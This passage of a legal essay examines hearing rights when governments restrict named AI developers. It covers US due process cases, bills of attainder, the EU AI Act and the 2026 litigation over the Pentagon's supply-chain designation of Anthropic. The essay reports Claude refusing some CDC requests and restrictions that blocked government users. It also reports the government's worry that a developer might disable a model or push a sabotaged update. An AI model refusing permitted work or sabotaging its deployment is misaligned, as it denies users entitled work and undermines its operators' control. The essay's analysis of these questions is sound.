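In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the owners of the land beside it according to how much each plot had benefited. Owners could send in written complaints, but the city fixed the charges without holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the owners were entitled to a hearing where they could argue their case and, if need be, offer proof. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%,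 and a landowner objected that it had been given no hearing. The Court ruled against the landowner. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and they are protected by their power over those who make it. The paving charges were different because they fell on a few people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

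A company's right to a hearing depends more on whether the decision rests on facts about that company or its model than on how many companies are affected. If a law covers every model above 10^26 operations and only six companies have one, the legislature has still relied on no fact about any of the six, so Larkfield cannot demand a hearing on whether 10^26 is a sensible number. If an agency designates Heron because of what the agency's testers found, the decision rests on facts about Heron, many of which Larkfield knows better than the agency does. A company named alone also has less political protection, because its rivals have little reason to lobby on its behalf.

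### How much of a hearing

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man who lost his disability benefits before any oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed what he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake that more procedure would prevent, and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. The Court ruled against him, partly because the decision to end his benefits depended on medical reports that he could answer in writing, and partly because he could have a full hearing later.

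A numerical example shows how the three factors interact, though judges don't calculate them this way. Suppose that wrongly restricting Heron would cost Larkfield $40 million, and that a prior hearing would prevent such a mistake in one case out of five. The hearing is worth $8 million on average. If it delays the order by ten days, it is worth holding unless each day of delay does more than $800,000 of expected harm. Harm on that scale is plausible if criminals are already using a jailbreak, but much less so for a model that officials have used for two years without complaint.

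Officials can therefore act first and listen afterwards in an emergency, for example by freezing a suspected terrorist's assets before they disappear. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an agency that cannot show a particular need for speed must first notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and let the company reply, at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this rule in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. Hesai won on that point, but the court sent the case back without cancelling the listing, so the company stayed on the list.

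### When Congress names the company

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or an easily identified group without a trial. Naming a company in a statute does not by itself violate this ban, because courts also ask whether the law punishes the company. They have accepted several laws that named technology companies for security reasons.

In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law the next year because Congress was protecting government computers rather than punishing the company. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar challenge by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to a law that kept its equipment out of federal purchasing. The 2024 law on TikTok went further and banned the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The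 D.C. Circuit held that this was not punishment either, since ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge.

The TikTok law also combined the two methods of coverage. It named TikTok directly and let the president add other large apps under the control of a foreign adversary, but only after public notice and a public report to Congress. Companies that Congress did not name therefore had more procedural protection than TikTok.

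A law that kept Heron out of federal agencies would probably survive if Congress had some evidence about Heron's security. A law that closed Larkfield by name would be much more vulnerable. The ban on attainder applies to legislatures, so a developer named by an official has to rely mainly on due process, free speech and the limits of the statute the official used.

### The European version

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm it, to see its file, and to receive reasons. The EU treaties also require reasons for general acts, but these need only describe the overall situation and the institution's aims. The reasons for an individual decision must explain the result for that company clearly enough for it to decide whether to sue and for a court to check the reasoning.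 Article 94 of the AI Act adds procedural rights from product safety law, which appear to give the provider of a designated model at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is too urgent to allow this.

A decision is also much easier to challenge in court than a rule. The addressee of a decision can go to the General Court within two months, as Zalando, Amazon and ByteDance did over their platform designations. Anyone who wants to challenge a law directly must show that it concerns them individually. The Court of Justice set a strict test for this in *Plaumann* (1963), where it held that a German importer of clementines was not individually concerned by a decision about duties on them, because anybody could start importing them. By the same logic, Larkfield could not directly challenge the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because anybody with enough money can train a large model.

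There are two ways round this. Since 2009, companies have been able to challenge a general act that is not legislation if it directly concerns them and needs no further measures to take effect. If the Commission changed the threshold by delegated act, a provider newly caught by it might therefore be able to sue, though it could not have sued over the original threshold. The other way is to obtain a decision and challenge that. Larkfield can object to the presumption of systemic risk and, if the Commission rejects the objection, challenge the rejection in court, where it can also argue that the underlying rule is invalid. A rebuttable presumption thus gives a company a decision to challenge, which a plain threshold does not. But the Commission has no deadline for answering, so Larkfield might first have to sue it for failing to act.

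### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The leading American case about naming an AI developer concerns a decision made in March 2026, when the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The case has nothing to do with a model's size or test scores. The designation letter named the company rather than a model, and covered the products and services of Anthropic, its subsidiaries and its affiliates. It therefore applied to Claude, the company's family of models, and to anything Anthropic might build later.

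The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but not those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

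The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The written justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated the following Monday. Anthropic received the department's letter on 4 March. It did not see the formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

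Hegseth used two statutes, which is why two courts became involved:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it | Required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest calls for immediate action |
| Where the company sues | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result by December 2026 | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won on 25 September |

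Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that hidden flaws in AI models are hard to find because the models are opaque. He thought the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on restrictions beyond those in law, criticised the department in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. The government told the D.C. Circuit in May that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off service over its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

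An army that depends on software has good reason to worry about a supplier that reserves the right to refuse some uses. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control in 2025, though that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. It is harder to see why this called for a security designation, when the department could have bought from another supplier.

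### The ruling of 27 August

Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco heard both sides on 30 July, as Lawfare reported, and ruled for Anthropic four weeks later on free speech, due process and statutory grounds.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had listed its hostility in the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. She also pointed out that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

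The due process finding is the most useful for AI law in general, because a short exchange of letters would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The department also tests each new version before using it. During the lawsuit the government stopped defending its claim about interference in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin held that a designation this damaging required advance notice, because the department controlled when it installed new models and had shown no urgency.

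She also found that Hegseth had misapplied Section 3252. She read the statute as covering covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on a contract term. The statute also requires the department to record a discussion of milder measures, which it had not done. The department's own regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from all dealings with the company.

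Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. In January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract permit any lawful use. Applying that general rule would have excluded Anthropic unless it accepted the condition, without anyone calling the company a danger to the country. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo and that existing rules seemed to cover subcontractors.

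### The designation that stayed in force

The other designation was still in force when Lin ruled. Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend it, but three judges refused in an order on 8 April (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The judges did not decide who was right. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they considered the loss mainly financial and its size unclear. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers. A suspension would have forced the military to keep working with an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains vital AI technology. They agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial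 objections and sped up the case.

A company that an authority designates on security grounds should expect the same result. The designation usually applies while the case goes on, because the government's interest is safety and the company's losses are financial, which judges tend to think can be dealt with later. The case here took almost seven months.

The government argued that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic in Washington because the two designations differed in statute, scope and procedure, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the court's opinion, also titled *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), that the department had ample support for its conclusion. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions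 into Claude, that these had more than once blocked requests from government users, and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He found no violation of free speech, because the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, and no violation of due process, because the department had promptly given notice and then a fair chance to respond.

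Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026), while the other two judges had asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

The different wording of the two statutes explains part of the conflict. A supplier that openly limits its product fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary", and Section 4713 expressly allows later notice in urgent cases. But the claim of urgency is weak, because Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, and the government spent the spring discussing how agencies could use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Because the designation covered the whole company, officials could not treat the model they distrusted differently from the one they wanted.

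The ruling also leaves officials a great deal of choice. The first of Katsas's three facts, that Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, is true of nearly every leading AI developer. The other two were specific to Anthropic, but refusals and disagreements over terms of use are common too. A published definition gives suppliers little protection if it covers most of them and an official decides which to name. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, objected that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

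On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

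### Orders that end before a court can rule

The Pentagon's designation lasted long enough for judges to examine it, but no judge ruled on whether the June export controls on Fable were lawful. Legion LegalTech, the customer that asked a court to set those controls aside, dropped its case once they ended.

It would have been hard to get a court ruling on the export controls during the 18 days they lasted. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, which is fast. A customer that sued over the export controls on Monday 15 June and got a ruling just as quickly would have had it on 2 July, two days after the Commerce Department lifted them.

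Federal courts decide only live disputes, but two exceptions might have helped Legion. A court can hear a case about an order that has ended if such orders are always too short to litigate and the same party is likely to face another. It can also continue a case if the government voluntarily stopped the challenged conduct but has not made it absolutely clear that it won't start again. Lin applied this second exception against the Pentagon, and Legion could have invoked it by pointing out that the Commerce Department had reserved the right to reimpose its controls. But few customers have a reason to pay lawyers to challenge an order that no longer affects them. The department can still rely on its new theory, that using a model over the internet counts as an export, in a future letter.

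A longer-lasting export order would also be difficult to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. MetLife won on an argument of that kind, and much of Lin's ruling also depended on that law, including the points about milder measures and the wrong official. A company challenging an export-control letter could argue only that it was unconstitutional or that the department exceeded its powers.

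The D.C. Circuit reads the second claim narrowly, requiring a challenger to show that officials broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), it refused to suspend the blacklisting of a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour. Lutnick's June letter might have been open to such a challenge, because the Act requires a public comment process for identifying emerging technologies, and the four House members had asked whether he had followed it. But he had also relied on the rule about military intelligence services, so a court could have upheld at least part of the letter without ruling on the comment process. Outside the courts, a company can appeal to an under secretary of the same department.

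### Secrecy, urgency and favouritism

Officials often have good reasons not to explain a restriction in advance. If they told Larkfield and its customers on Friday that they would restrict Heron on Monday, anyone who wanted to misuse it would have the weekend to do so. But courts on both sides of the Atlantic have held that this justifies only a short delay in giving reasons. In *Kadi* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that officials may freeze a terrorism suspect's assets without warning, but it annulled the freeze on Kadi's because they had never given him the evidence against him.

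Dodd-Frank shows how a statute can do this. When the Financial Stability Oversight Council uses its emergency power, it must notify the firm within 24 hours and hold any hearing the firm requests within 15 days of the request. Under that timetable, the Commerce Department would have had to notify Anthropic by 13 June, and a hearing requested that day would have taken place by 28 June, before the controls ended. An AI law could also make an emergency order expire after, say, 30 days unless the authority had published its reasons. Officials could still issue short orders, but they could not renew them indefinitely without explaining why.

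Keeping evidence secret is easier to defend than keeping criteria secret. Courts can let an agency withhold classified material, review that material in private, and require the agency to share the rest. The Pentagon case did not need this arrangement, because the government filed its whole record on the public docket. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency could keep its test questions secret and still tell Larkfield that Heron had broken into 34 of 50 networks when the limit was 30. Larkfield could then answer that the testers had used a version without safeguards, or had counted one network twice. If officials said only that Heron was covered, Larkfield could not correct even a simple mistake.

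Due process law may not require them to say more. To claim a hearing, a company normally has to show damage to its reputation together with the loss of some legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts. A designation under the order is unpublished and brings a model into a voluntary scheme, so it may involve neither. Courts also do not easily recognise the loss to a developer that delays a launch because it fears what officials might do next. Due process therefore protects companies least when the government relies on informal pressure.

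Secrecy also hides favouritism. Anthropic could prove retaliation largely because the president and the secretary had posted their reasons on social media. If officials were more discreet, the record could look nearly the same whether they disliked a company or feared its model. With published criteria, officials who restricted Heron at a score of 34 would have to explain why a rival's model that scored 38 went on sale.

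### Are published thresholds fairer to small developers?

Published thresholds help small developers find out whether the rules apply to them, which the secret White House framework does not. But published thresholds compare less favorably on whether developers can influence or challenge the rules.

Under *Bi-Metallic*, the remedy for a bad general rule is political. OpenAI or Google can lobby for a higher threshold or a more favorable way of counting, while a startup with thirty employees mostly has to accept the result. Established companies may even welcome a threshold whose paperwork they can easily afford, since the same paperwork takes a much larger share of a small rival's budget. A revenue test like California's reduces that problem, but a compute threshold does so only while large training runs remain expensive.

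The right to object is also more useful to a company with money. A startup, unlike a large developer, may lack the staff to prepare an objection within the AI Act's two-week deadline. Individual designation is no cheaper to contest. MetLife and Anthropic could pay for months of litigation, but a company that depended on one model could run out of cash before the first hearing. Designation does help a small developer by making the authority build its case first, at least when the law requires it to give reasons before the duties begin.

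Legislators can combine a published test with a short individual hearing, and the Supreme Court has approved something similar. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), it let the Social Security agency use a general rule to settle what jobs exist for people with given abilities, so that each hearing dealt only with the claimant's own abilities. An AI law could likewise fix by rule which hacking test counts and what score is too high. The hearing would then be about whether Heron really scored that high, which Larkfield's own engineers could argue without constitutional lawyers. A small developer would benefit even more if the authority paid for a second test whenever the first result was close to the line.
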